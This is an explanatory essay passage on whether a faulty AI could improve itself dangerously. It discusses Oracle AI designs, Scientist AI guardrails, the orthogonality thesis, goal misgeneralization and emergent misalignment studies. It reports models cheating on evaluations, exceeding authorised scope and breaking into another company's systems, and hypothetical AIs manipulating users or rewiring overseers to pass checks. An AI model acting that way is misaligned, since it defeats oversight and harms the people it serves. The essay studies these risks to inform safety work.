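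Loosemore agreed with Hibbard and tried to locate the contradiction. He thought the scenarios all assume a type of system he called Canonical Logical AI. It stores statements about the world, each with a degree of truth, reasons from them by fixed rules, and takes whichever action scores best against an explicit goal. It may be uncertain about many things, but once it has concluded that the dopamine drip is the best plan, it goes ahead, and nothing people tell it can make it check whether its reasoning has gone wrong. Loosemore called this the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility.

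A very intelligent system would also know that its reasoning is fallible. Some of its concepts are vague, its probabilities contain errors, and new information can overturn its beliefs. Updates to its reasoning software may have unexpected effects, and it often has to cut a search short for lack of time or computing power. Loosemore calls the AI logically incoherent because it knows that its conclusions can be badly wrong but acts as if they couldn't be. He imagines the programmers telling it that the drip plan results from a design error, which is the sort of error it knows it can make. The scenario only makes sense if the AI replies that it doesn't care.

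One precaution is checking code, which compares the AI's goal with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had called this an extremely good idea but warned that the AI might satisfy the check by rewiring the programmers' brains so that they approved. Loosemore answered that an AI required to ask before acting would have to ask before it rewired anyone. That is a good answer if the check covers every action, including actions that affect the people doing the checking, but a check on only the final plan would leave the loophole open.

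Loosemore expected the AI to repair itself even if its makers had designed it badly. After noticing the contradiction, it would look for a design without one, and the best choice would be a design that takes as much context into account as possible, which he calls Swarm Relaxation Intelligence. In such a system, huge numbers of small elements keep adjusting to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as they can. No single line of code determines the system's goals, so a mistake in one place matters much less. A plan to force everybody onto a drip would conflict with many other things the system had learned about people. Loosemore counted about seven billion human beings as working examples of this design, and no example of a logical AI at that level. The AI would also make its checking code as secure as it could, so he concluded that even the worst-designed logical AI would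 end up safe.

The AI might not see any contradiction to repair. It might count its makers' disapproval as evidence of a mistake, or only as a fact about people that has no bearing on its goal. But even if Loosemore is right, he has not shown that a faulty AI would be unable to improve itself. His argument depends on the AI being able to find a deep flaw in its own design and replace the whole design with a better one. Loosemore also accepted that an intelligence explosion could happen. Two years earlier, he and the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel had published a chapter called "Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable".

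### Faulty programs in daily use

Another, more direct reply to Kruel's remark about faulty software was that a lot of it does its job well enough for people to use it. It may work only under perfect conditions, need restarting after each use, or have unwanted side effects.

The commenter's example was the buffer overflow, a common cause of security failures. A program might set aside memory for a 100-character name and never check the name's length. If someone enters a longer one, the extra characters overwrite neighbouring memory, and an attacker who chooses them carefully may be able to take control of the computer. A program can run for years with this fault because hardly anyone has a name that long.

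This is very close to what Kruel found so odd. The programmers got the hard part right, perhaps a whole web browser, but left out a limit that would have taken one line. They didn't notice because the program worked without it. If they had left out something the browser needed to show a page, they would have noticed on the first day. Programmers can easily forget a simple limit, and the better the rest of the program works, the longer they may take to notice.

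The reply has weaknesses too. Programs that failed completely never reached the public, so the success of software in daily use doesn't show how often a faulty design works. A program with a buffer overflow also doesn't seek out the long names that trigger it, whereas Kruel's opponents were worried about an AI that would put all its ability into pursuing the wrong goal. And engineers often do get things right. A commenter who was sceptical of the warnings mentioned the *Titanic* and the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, and noted that accidents nobody had foreseen as a calculated risk are usually a small part of the danger from engineering. But the bridge is also an example of the problem, because it carried traffic for four months in 1940 before the wind destroyed it.

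### Which faults the objection covers

Kruel's point about software that fails at its job, the prediction that a seed AI would crash, and the example of endless ones all concern capability faults. They are strong arguments that an AI with very many such faults would not start an intelligence explosion. If hardly any of its attempts at improvement succeed, k is below 1 and the process dies out. The arguments are weaker for a minimally reliable AGI with a good checker to discard its failures. Those failures could still stop the loop if they damaged the checker, or if each one took months to discover.

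The missing limit, the badly worded goal and the dopamine drip are goal faults. Buggy programs tend to crash, but a system with a goal fault can keep working. Dismissing the danger from goal faults therefore requires either Kruel's claim that people able to build a self-improving AI would also set proper limits, or Loosemore's claim that the AI would correct its own goal. Kruel's limits might prevent an explosion if they restricted the AI's self-improvement as well as the number of paperclips it could make. Loosemore's self-repair would make an explosion safer, but would not prevent one.

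## The case for an AI that only answers questions

If nobody can be sure that a powerful AI is free of faults, one precaution is to have it only inform people and leave any action to them. An Oracle at a city's waterworks, for example, would recommend a chlorine dose to an engineer, who could compare it with last week's, ask for an explanation, or ignore it.

Like anyone who checks an AI's answers, the engineer will notice a misplaced decimal point more easily than a fault in the AI's goals. If the AI aimed to pass the official water test rather than to make the water clean, its recommendations could look sensible and give good results wherever inspectors take samples, even if the water elsewhere was not clean. Much of the work on Oracles is therefore about answers that look right but mislead the reader.

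### The 2012 paper on Oracle AI

*Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) analyses the idea of an Oracle, an AI that only answers questions. Giving a superintelligent system the right goals had proved harder than expected, and an Oracle seemed less demanding to build. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) explains that supporters hoped an Oracle would let people postpone the problem of goals and then help them solve it. People could ask the Oracle how to build a safe agent before anyone built one.

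The 2012 paper concludes that an Oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. It reviews ways of confining an Oracle so that it can affect the world only through its answers, but a clever enough answer could still do harm. In a passage that Sarma and Hay quote, the three researchers warn that an advanced Oracle "can literally offer us the world". It might promise an end to poverty or disease in return for more power, and a user who cares about other people would find that offer hard to refuse. The engineer's right to say no protects the city only if the Oracle can't persuade her to say yes, or has no reason to try.

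### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) tried to remove an Oracle's reason to manipulate its users. They assumed that the Oracle has unlimited intelligence and that at least one possible answer would lead its users to release it, because a design that is safe under those conditions should also be safe with a weaker Oracle. They described the Oracle as a system that chooses the answer with the highest expected reward, where the reward is a number that its makers define.

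If the makers switched the Oracle off before anyone saw its answer, it could gain nothing by influencing readers. But it would have no reason to give a useful answer either. Armstrong and O'Rourke's *counterfactual Oracle* gets round this by making the reward depend on chance:

1. The Oracle answers a question without knowing whether anyone will read the answer.
2. Usually, people do read it. The Oracle first shuts down with a reward of zero, so nothing that happens afterwards can earn it anything.
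3. Occasionally, the system erases the answer unread. An automatic scorer waits to find out what really happens and then rewards the Oracle for accuracy.

The reward is R = I × S, where S is the accuracy score and I is 1 if nobody reads the answer and 0 if somebody does.

Suppose the chance of erasure is 1% and people ask 1,000 questions. About ten answers go unread and earn a reward, while people read the other 990. For one question, the Oracle might choose between an honest answer that would score 80 and a manipulative one that would score 30 but have a huge effect on its readers. The honest answer has an expected reward of 0.8 and the manipulative one 0.3. The effect on readers adds nothing, because the Oracle earns no reward when people read its answer. Cutting the chance of erasure to 0.1% makes both expected rewards ten times smaller but leaves the honest answer ahead. The Oracle can't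 tell which answers will count, so it does best by being accurate every time.

The accuracy score also has to reward honest estimates. Suppose a company's profit is equally likely to be 10 or 20, and the penalty is the square of the error. An answer of 15 always gets a penalty of 25. An answer of 10 gets a penalty of either 0 or 100, with an average of 50. The Oracle therefore does best by reporting the average it actually expects. Statisticians call such a score a proper scoring rule.

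Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the predictions, the companies' profits ranged from 25 down to 0 in steps of 1. If people did read a prediction, investors and customers reacted to it, and the company made 70% of its original profit plus 60% of the predicted one. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after a published prediction of 6. The network learned only from predictions that were erased before anyone read them. Its error fell to zero on those but not on the published ones, because it kept predicting the profit each company would make if nobody read the prediction.

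An Oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions would do better to predict 10.5 for that company, since 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. The forecast would be right, but only because publishing it had raised the company's profit by three quarters. The counterfactual Oracle has no reason to influence profits this way. The experiment shows what such an Oracle would learn to predict, but not how a very persuasive one would behave, because the network was far too simple to manipulate anyone.

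The design suits questions whose answers a machine can measure later, such as next month's rainfall or a share price. The answers can be long, and people can ask several questions at once by adding up the scores for each answer. The design also suits warnings. If officials ask how many people a flood will kill, the Oracle answers for a world without its warning, which tells them how many deaths there are to prevent. It can't tell them how many people will die once they act on the forecast.

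The counterfactual Oracle is much less useful when nobody would normally find out the right answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. People must be ready to test the treatment if the answer is erased, and give the result to the scorer. With 1,000 treatments and a 1% chance of erasure, that means about ten trials, which is worthwhile if the Oracle already knows a lot of medicine. An Oracle that still has to learn from its scores would need about 50,000 questions to get 500 scores. People must also accept that some answers are permanently lost. If they put an erased question to a second Oracle, the first could foresee this, and its answer would describe a world in which people had read the second Oracle's answer.

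All of this removes one motive for giving misleading answers, as long as the Oracle can't tamper with the scorer. It doesn't fix capability faults. An Oracle that has little information about floods will forecast them poorly, however good its incentives are.

### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *low-bandwidth Oracle*, limits how the AI can influence people. Its makers list answers they consider safe, and the Oracle picks one. In the extreme case, it can only answer yes or no, which leaves very little room for persuasion.

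This Oracle gets its reward after people have read its answer. If it is asked which of five companies' shares will do best over the next week, it could get 1 point for naming the best performer, 0.75 for the second best, and so on down to 0 for the worst. But people act on what they read, so the answer can change the result it is meant to predict. If the five shares are little known, naming any one of them may bring in enough buyers to make it the best performer.

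The best questions for this design have answers that stay the same whether or not anyone hears them, such as which of five compounds has the highest melting point. A question can also be suitable if hearing the answer affects the outcome but doesn't change which option is best. Suppose one film would sell 10 million tickets and its nearest rival 6 million, and a mention by the Oracle adds a million. Naming the rival would raise its sales to only 7 million, so the Oracle still does best by naming the film that was already ahead.

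The low-bandwidth Oracle can also answer questions of judgement, even when an automatic scorer could not assess the answers. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, the Oracle chooses a research project to fund. People could fund its choice and another project picked at random, then base the reward on how much better the Oracle's choice turned out. That comparison can be entirely a matter of opinion, but making it requires funding a second project.

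An Oracle limited to short answers can't design a new drug or explain a theory. If people write out every option themselves, it also can't suggest anything they haven't thought of. They might try to get around these limits by asking many small questions, but twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to single out one of about a million possibilities, and a series of answers can be dangerous even when each one alone is harmless. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require that each reward depend only on the next answer. If several Oracles each supply part of an answer, people have to score and shut down each one before starting the next, or the Oracles might cooperate.

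### Answers that a machine can check

Sarma and Hay identified mathematics as a field in which people would not have to trust the Oracle at all. They used "oracle" more narrowly, to mean a system that answers questions in one field, often as part of a larger AI. They modeled it on computer algebra systems, programs such as Mathematica that solve equations and work out integrals. They proposed joining these systems to theorem provers, programs that help people build a proof and check every step against fixed axioms.

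In mathematics, checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to give 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone told that they are 83 and 97 can confirm it with one multiplication. The check works equally well whether the answer came from a genius, a faulty program or a liar. A statement about all numbers needs a proof, which a theorem prover can check regardless of its source.

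A computer algebra system without a prover can make mistakes that are easy to miss in a long calculation. For example, one might simplify √(x²) to x, which is right when x is 3 but wrong when x is −3, because √9 is 3. A prover would reject this step unless the user had stated that x is not negative. Sarma and Hay were concerned that a more general AI might exploit flaws like these to give its users answers that are hard to verify.

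They considered the question-answering systems of the time, including Watson, the IBM program that beat the best human players at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. They thought these systems worked in too many different ways, and would change too much, to be good models for studying Oracle safety. Large language models have since taken over much of question answering. Proof checking still relies on the same basic principle, which makes it a better foundation for a safety measure.

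A checked proof shows only that the conclusion follows from the stated premises. A prover could confirm that a route is the shortest way to Portland, Maine, when the driver meant Portland, Oregon. Writing a proof in a form that a prover accepts is also slow. Sarma and Hay say it is often harder than the most rigorous work in pure mathematics, so people mostly use provers for chips and critical software, where mistakes are expensive. They suggest that provers could also help show that parts of an AI's own software work correctly. But most questions about medicine, politics or the behaviour of another AI have no proof to check.

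### Scientist AI

The best-known current version of the idea comes from Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world without trying to change it. Its world model would produce theories that could explain the available data. Its inference machine would use those theories to answer questions and attach a probability to each answer.

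Bengio and his co-authors say that an agent needs intelligence, goals and possible actions, each of which comes in degrees. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is fully conscious but paralysed, may be very intelligent and have goals but can do almost nothing about them. A low-bandwidth Oracle is in a similar position. Scientist AI is also restricted in what it can do, but its makers want it to have no goals either. It would still know a great deal about goals, because it has to predict people who have them, just as a historian with no wish to attack anyone can explain why a general did.

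Bengio and colleagues expected Scientist AI to have three main uses: helping researchers, acting as a guardrail that blocks dangerous actions by AI agents, and helping people build more intelligent AI. The third use matters for whether an Oracle could start an intelligence explosion. Like the counterfactual Oracle, Scientist AI could make predictions about a world in which it does not exist or has no influence. Its users would ask about such a world directly, whereas the counterfactual Oracle depends on actually erasing some of its answers.

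According to the paper, somebody could still turn Scientist AI into an agent. A user could ask what to do to achieve some goal, follow the answer, report what happened and ask again. Preventing this would require security, laws and further guardrails as well as a good design.

### How it separates facts from goals

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe the design in much more detail. They think present AI systems may acquire goals by accident during two stages of training. Language models first learn to imitate human writing, which expresses people's wishes and fears. Developers then reward the models for answers that people like, which encourages flattery and possibly manipulation. The new design changes both stages.

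Before training, this method labels most of the text as claims that somebody made. The sentence "Red is the best color" becomes a record that a particular person said so. The system then has to explain why the person said it, and must always consider the possible explanation that the claim is true. Direct measurements, computer calculations and proofs count as facts.

Suppose thousands of advertisements say that a pill cures colds, and the system initially gives this claim a 10% chance of being true. Companies would be 95% likely to run such advertisements if the pill worked and 90% likely if it didn't, so the advertisements raise the probability only to about 10.5%, no matter how often the same companies repeat them. A careful trial with a good result, which is 80% likely if the pill works and 5% likely if it doesn't, would then raise the probability to about 65%. A system that only imitated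 what people write might instead repeat the advertisements' claim.

During training, Scientist AI is never rewarded for the effects of its answers, a property Bengio and colleagues call *consequence invariance*. Its developers train it on a fixed set of data and may not choose between versions based on what happened after people used them. They can add those events to a later version's data, but only as more facts to explain. This goes further than the counterfactual Oracle, which still seeks a reward but can't get one by influencing readers. Scientist AI is supposed to have no preference about what happens. Critics of Oracles doubt that a system can answer hard questions without goals of some kind.

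Separate code controls what happens to each prediction. Before releasing an answer, the code uses the predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the chance of harm. If the increase is above a set limit, the code withholds the answer. The code compares odds, so a rise in the chance of a disaster from 0.1% to 0.2% counts as roughly a doubling, although it is only a tenth of a percentage point.

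### What the safety argument covers

The main mathematical result of the 2026 paper is that the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. Bengio and colleagues group possible predictors by how well they do on the training objective, and R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the most that training could multiply this share. For example, if R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million.

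It is difficult to show that R and C are both small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because causing a very serious disaster would take many false answers that fit together. If a harmful plan needed 20 false assurances of safety, each with an independent 10% chance of occurring, the chance of all 20 would be 1 in 10²⁰. They expect C to be small because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers, so training does not directly favour dangerous answers.

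The false assurances might not be independent. If the training data contain nothing about a certain kind of poison, the system could wrongly call 20 different steps safe for the same reason. The paper's guarantee does not cover this case, because it measures safety against what the data support, and the data may not cover every danger. The guarantee also excludes deliberate misuse, agents that people build around the predictor, and mistakes caused by too little computing power. The argument is therefore mostly about goal faults. It gives much less assurance about capability faults, which Bengio and colleagues hope to limit by having the system express uncertainty and decline to answer.

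The argument also depends on correctly labelling statements as claims or facts. The paper lists what this labelling must achieve but gives no finished procedure for it. A system that mistook a confident opinion for a measurement would treat the opinion as a fact it had to accept, and could absorb the human biases that the labels are supposed to keep out.

### What LawZero has built and tested

Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. It planned to show that the method works on open-source models before training anything larger, according to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025). In September 2026 Canada and Germany promised the nonprofit up to 300 million Canadian dollars, which LawZero (2026) said would pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and its own computing capacity in Canada.

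Most of what LawZero has published so far is design and argument. Of the three publications featured on its research page in late November 2026, only one reported an experiment. Researchers disturbed the internal activity of existing language models while they processed a particular sentence, either by blanking out part of the activity or by adding random noise. When asked which sentence had been disturbed, the models could easily identify it, often without a single mistake. After seeing some examples, they could also learn to tell the two kinds of disturbance apart.

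Developers sometimes use the blanking technique in training, so a model that can detect it might be able to tell when it is being trained and behave differently. This is a reason to want an AI with no goals to hide, but it doesn't show whether LawZero can build one. In early December 2026, LawZero still said that it was "developing" Scientist AI. According to Be Giant's November 2026 article *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

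The first product will be a guardrail for other companies' AI systems. It will estimate the chance that an action could cause harm and block the action if the risk is too high. No person will review its answers before they take effect, which departs from the original reason for building an Oracle. The guardrail can only allow or block actions that another AI proposes, but errors in either direction still matter. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful, and the guardrail catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It would block nine harmful actions and about 100 harmless ones, and allow one harmful action. A stricter limit might catch that one too, but it would also interrupt much more useful work.

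A guardrail also has to understand what the agent is doing. Bengio has said that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it watches, as TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reports. LawZero therefore has to make its system nearly as capable as the best commercial agents and keep improving it as they improve.

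## Whether a system can work well and still pursue the wrong goal

An AI with a faulty goal can go through an intelligence explosion only if the fault leaves its abilities intact. People who worry about this think that abilities and goals are largely separate, so a fault in one need not damage the other. But Loosemore thought a system could not be brilliant at everything else and still be badly wrong about what people had asked it to do.

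### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the first view its usual name, the orthogonality thesis. The thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, which is something an agent wants for its own sake. For example, a superintelligent AI's only aim could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate the digits of pi for ever.

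Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding the means to an end. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he doesn't care about pain that will happen on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on any other day. Parfit argued that this preference is irrational, but the man could still be an excellent planner who, for example, schedules all his dental appointments for Tuesdays.

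One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is good and then want to do it. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that a belief never moves anyone to act without some desire, so on his view discovering what is good wouldn't be enough. Bostrom finds Hume's view helpful but doesn't rely on it, because even if some beliefs do motivate, an agent might have another desire strong enough to override them.

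Bostrom allows a few exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long. He also says in a footnote that the thesis is about what is logically possible. It doesn't establish how easy it would be to give a superintelligent agent a particular goal, or how often engineers would accidentally produce a capable system with a bad one. It therefore rebuts the claim that a brilliant AI with a foolish goal is a contradiction, but not the claim that no real project would ever build one.

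### Understanding people without being moved

Loosemore thought there was a contradiction. In his example, an AI puts everyone on a dopamine drip even though it knows that its reasoning is fallible and its programmers have told it that the plan is a mistake. The reply is that the AI may be right about all the facts. According to *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a forum comment on his essay, Yudkowsky expects such an AI to understand the protests and update its beliefs, so it will know that the drip isn't what its programmers wanted and that they now regard its goal as an error. But nobody programmed it to want what its programmers want, so this knowledge gives it no reason to stop.

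People are in a similar position. They evolved sexual desire because it led to children. A biologist can understand this and still use contraception without contradiction, because having as many descendants as possible was never her goal. The comparison isn't exact, since natural selection has no intentions, but it shows that knowing why a desire arose need not change it.

The obvious remedy is to program the AI to do what people mean. Loosemore's critics thought this would be hard because of the order in which things happen:

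1. Programmers write a first version of the AI, which doesn't yet understand people well.
2. They have to give it a goal in a form that this version can use, such as a measure of how pleased people seem.
3. The AI improves itself in whatever ways serve that goal.
4. The later version understands exactly what the programmers meant, but it still has the goal from step 2.

The programmers can't ask the version in step 4 how to write the goal in step 2. An AI also doesn't need to understand human values to get through step 3. Writing better programs and knowing what people would want are different skills, and the first is much easier to test. Bostrom adds that an agent will usually try to keep its final goal, because it is less likely to achieve the goal if it stops wanting to. He allows for exceptions, such as an agent whose final goal is to become compassionate.

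Large language models have weakened the argument about timing. They learn a great deal about what people mean from human writing before developers train them for any particular job, so some of the understanding in step 4 now comes before step 2. Developers can also use that understanding in training. In constitutional AI, a language model criticises and revises its own answers according to a list of written principles, and developers then train it on the revised answers. This is quite close to asking the AI to help correct its own goals. But developers still have to make the model act on what it understands, and the training might only teach it to give answers that look right.

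### Loosemore's answer

Loosemore regarded "it knows but doesn't care" as a restatement of the contradiction. In a longer version of his essay, he asked why an AI would ignore an inconvenient truth only once. If it could dismiss overwhelming evidence against the drip plan, he argued, it had probably been dismissing evidence throughout its development, and in that case it would never have become superintelligent. He compared this to a contradiction in a logical reasoning system, which gradually spreads through everything the system believes. He also said that the rigid logical design behind these scenarios "just does not work" and would never produce an AI as intelligent as a person.

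Loosemore also accused his opponents of designing their imaginary AI to fail. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI rewires its programmers' brains because that is the most efficient way to get their approval. Loosemore replied that a designer could give efficiency a low priority. Someone in the discussion answered that the scenarios were only illustrations. Designers can probably prevent any particular disaster once somebody has described it, but there may be many others that nobody has thought of.

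The dispute depends on whether ignoring people's wishes is the same kind of mistake as ignoring evidence. Suppose an AI designs bridges. If it ignores an engineer who says that a bridge will collapse, it will build bad bridges, and its makers will soon find out. But it can ignore residents who say they don't want a bridge and still build excellent ones. Loosemore's argument that the fault would spread is convincing in the first case. In the second, he would have to show that pleasing the residents was part of the AI's goal.

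In the dopamine case, whether the drip plan is a mistake depends on the goal the programmers actually put into the machine, even if their notes say "make people happy" either way. If the goal is human happiness in the ordinary sense, the plan rests on a factual error about happiness, and an intelligent AI should accept the correction. If the goal is a high reading on a dopamine sensor, the plan contains no error.

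His critics also have to show that ordinary methods of development would sometimes produce a capable AI with a substitute goal of this kind without its makers noticing in time, not just that such an AI is logically possible.

### The coin at the end of the level

In an early demonstration, Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an AI to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts an AI so that it earns more reward. Reaching the coin earned 10 points, and nothing else earned any. The game generates its levels automatically, so the AI could not succeed by memorising a few of them. *CoinRun* (2023), which repeated the experiment, used 100,000 levels.

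In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random places. The AI still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had learned to go right rather than to get the coin. During training, the two had always earned the same reward, so nobody could have told from its scores which one it had learned.

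Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. They distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the character would have died or got stuck. To find out more precisely what the AI was pursuing, they made the wall at the end permeable. The character reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. Yet the part of the AI that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall. So two parts of the same program had learned different wrong goals, and the character still played well.

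In the 2023 repetition, the AI's character got the coin in about 59% of levels, but a crude program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in about 56%, because the coin was often on the way. Most of the AI's successes may therefore have been luck. Counting coins without this comparison would have made the AI seem to seek them much more than it did.

In another game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which used up one key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it was always worth picking up another key. When they reversed the ratio, half of the keys were useless, but the AI went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest, because it had learned to pursue keys for their own sake.

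Small changes to the training levels could fix these faults. The AI became much better at going for the coin when as few as 2% of the levels had a randomly placed one. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that varying the coin's position within only the last fifth of each level was enough to make the AI go to a coin anywhere. This supports the objectors, because it shows that a goal fault can be easy to repair. But the researchers knew what to vary because they had deliberately designed the training to produce the fault. Makers of a more general AI would have to guess which features of its training had always happened to occur together.

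CoinRun shows that a trained system can be competent and still pursue the wrong goal. It can't show that a system might understand what its makers want and still not act on it, because an AI that receives only a game's pixels has no information about its makers.

### Bad code and bad advice

Language models allow a test that is closer to Loosemore's case. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the examples were 6,000 programming requests, each with an answer containing a security flaw. Some of the model's answers to questions unrelated to programming then called for the eradication of humanity, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly, or told users to electrocute themselves. A version fine-tuned on secure code did not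 behave like this. Researchers call the effect emergent misalignment.

How often the model gave misaligned answers depended on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked out afterwards for their interesting results, but 6% on 48 questions that Betley's team had fixed in advance. The 6% figure is the fairer estimate, and it means the model answered normally most of the time.

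The effect doesn't depend on code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that training GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance or car maintenance, among other subjects, caused even more misalignment than training it on insecure code. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurdly wrong advice, such as never to see a doctor. This makes the problem harder to remove by checking the training data, since reviewers are most likely to miss subtle errors.

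Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the result in GPT-4o but found it much less often in other models. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, twice each, and compared them with versions trained on secure code. Only two models became clearly more misaligned both times, and three others did so once. The tests asked the models to finish sentences, including one about what they would do if somebody betrayed their trust. Both versions of DeepSeek-V3.1 answered fluently, but the one trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the one trained on insecure code described hunting the person down with a gun.

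The two models that were affected both times were among the largest, with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Larger models are usually more capable, so if emergent misalignment were a form of incompetence, one would expect it to affect them less. But larger models are not always more capable, and 12 models are too few to settle the matter.

Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies of each model during training and looked for the last one that was not yet misaligned. On average, that copy had learned 93% of what the full training taught about the task. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping there kept at least 90% of the skill. A developer who tests often enough, and for the right thing, could therefore avoid much of the problem.

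Later work suggests that the effect is common but fragile. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, but much of this came from a difference in the length of the training answers. When the lengths were equal, the researchers could repeatedly misalign and realign the models. They concluded that earlier demonstrations may have overestimated how robust the effect is. However, *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that 27% of a model's answers to unrelated prompts were misaligned after training on medical data, 35% after finance and 27% after sports.

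In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) applied 13 sets of training data to eight open models. They warn that the usual tests can mistake a loss of capability for misalignment, a confusion that also recurs in the argument about faulty AI. Their own test therefore counts only coherent answers and measures capability separately. It also leaves out questions close to the training subject, because a model trained to give bad medical advice can be expected to give more of it. Models trained on the same prompts with good answers showed almost no effect. They also found that two models with the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in how they misbehaved, such as how often they deceived people or gave dangerous instructions.

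Loosemore was partly right to expect a fault in one place to spread, since a fault in a model's code did spread to its advice about money and friendship. The fault changed what the models recommended, but they could still write coherent answers. Its spread may help testers, who can find it by asking about something else. These experiments are less useful as evidence for an AI that directs everything toward a single wrong goal, because a model that gives an alarming answer to one question in 16 and sensible answers to the rest doesn't seem to be pursuing any goal very consistently.

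### Leading models in 2026

In all of these experiments, the researchers produced the fault on purpose. By 2026, there was also evidence of it in leading commercial models, whose makers had strong reasons to avoid it.

In June 2026, METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, reported estimates of the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimates were 11.3 hours, about 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the model's cheating.

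How a tester scores cheating can change a model's measured time horizon, which depends on the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, does four properly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 67% (four out of six) if the tester excludes the tasks on which it cheated. The first method would put these tasks beyond the model's horizon, while the other two would put them within it.

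METR doesn't regard any of its three figures as robust, so they can't establish how capable GPT-5.6 Sol is. But even the lowest is longer than a normal working day, which suggests that a faulty system can still work well. Some of the cheating might be a capability fault, if the model misunderstood what the rules allowed. A model that understands the task but pursues the score instead has a goal fault, and greater ability will help it find more ways to cheat.

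In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of its newer model GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This supports both sides. The model was good enough for OpenAI to plan a release, and it still sometimes exceeded its permissions. But OpenAI found the fault in testing, which fits the prediction by Kruel and others that developers would find such faults in weaker systems before the systems became really dangerous.

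This kind of testing protects less against an intelligence explosion than against a bad product, because a model can contribute to AI research inside the company without ever being released to the public. Tests can also cause harm. According to METR, OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation in July 2026 broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Loosemore thought that a very intelligent AI would know the difference between making people happy and putting them on a drip, and present language models do. They can explain why almost nobody would want the drip, and they usually act on what people mean, not their literal words. This makes the crudest scenarios less likely, but it doesn't remove the goal faults that researchers have found, because a model can know that the tester didn't want it to cheat and cheat anyway.

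Whether such a fault would slow an intelligence explosion depends on what the AI wants. If it wants a high score, it may fake an improvement to its own software, which adds nothing to the next round. Enough fakes would bring k below 1, so this kind of goal fault can stop the loop, as a capability fault can, unless a checker catches them. An AI that wanted more computing power, or anything else that takes real ability to get, would have a reason to make real improvements. Those would pass an accurate performance test even though the AI's goal was wrong.

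## Whether errors build up or get corrected as a system improves itself

An AI that starts with the right goal might lose it later. Each time it rewrites part of itself, it can make a mistake, and a mistake in the part that holds its goal may pass to every later version. Over many rewrites, even a tiny risk each time could add up, unless something finds and removes the mistakes.

### How a small risk adds up

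In a 2013 comment under Fox and Sotala's essay, Yudkowsky argued that a project can't let each self-modification carry an independent chance of warping the AI's goals. Over a billion modifications, he wrote, any such chance "will sum to ~1".

If the chance is p, the goals survive one modification with probability 1 − p and n modifications with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that something corrupts them along the way is therefore

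1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is one in a million, the chance of corruption is about 63% after a million modifications and practically 100% after a billion. But if p is one in ten billion, the chance after a billion modifications is only about 9.5%, so Yudkowsky's "any" is too strong. The result depends on p × n, the expected number of corruptions. The goals will probably survive if this number is well below 1 and almost certainly won't if it is well above 1.

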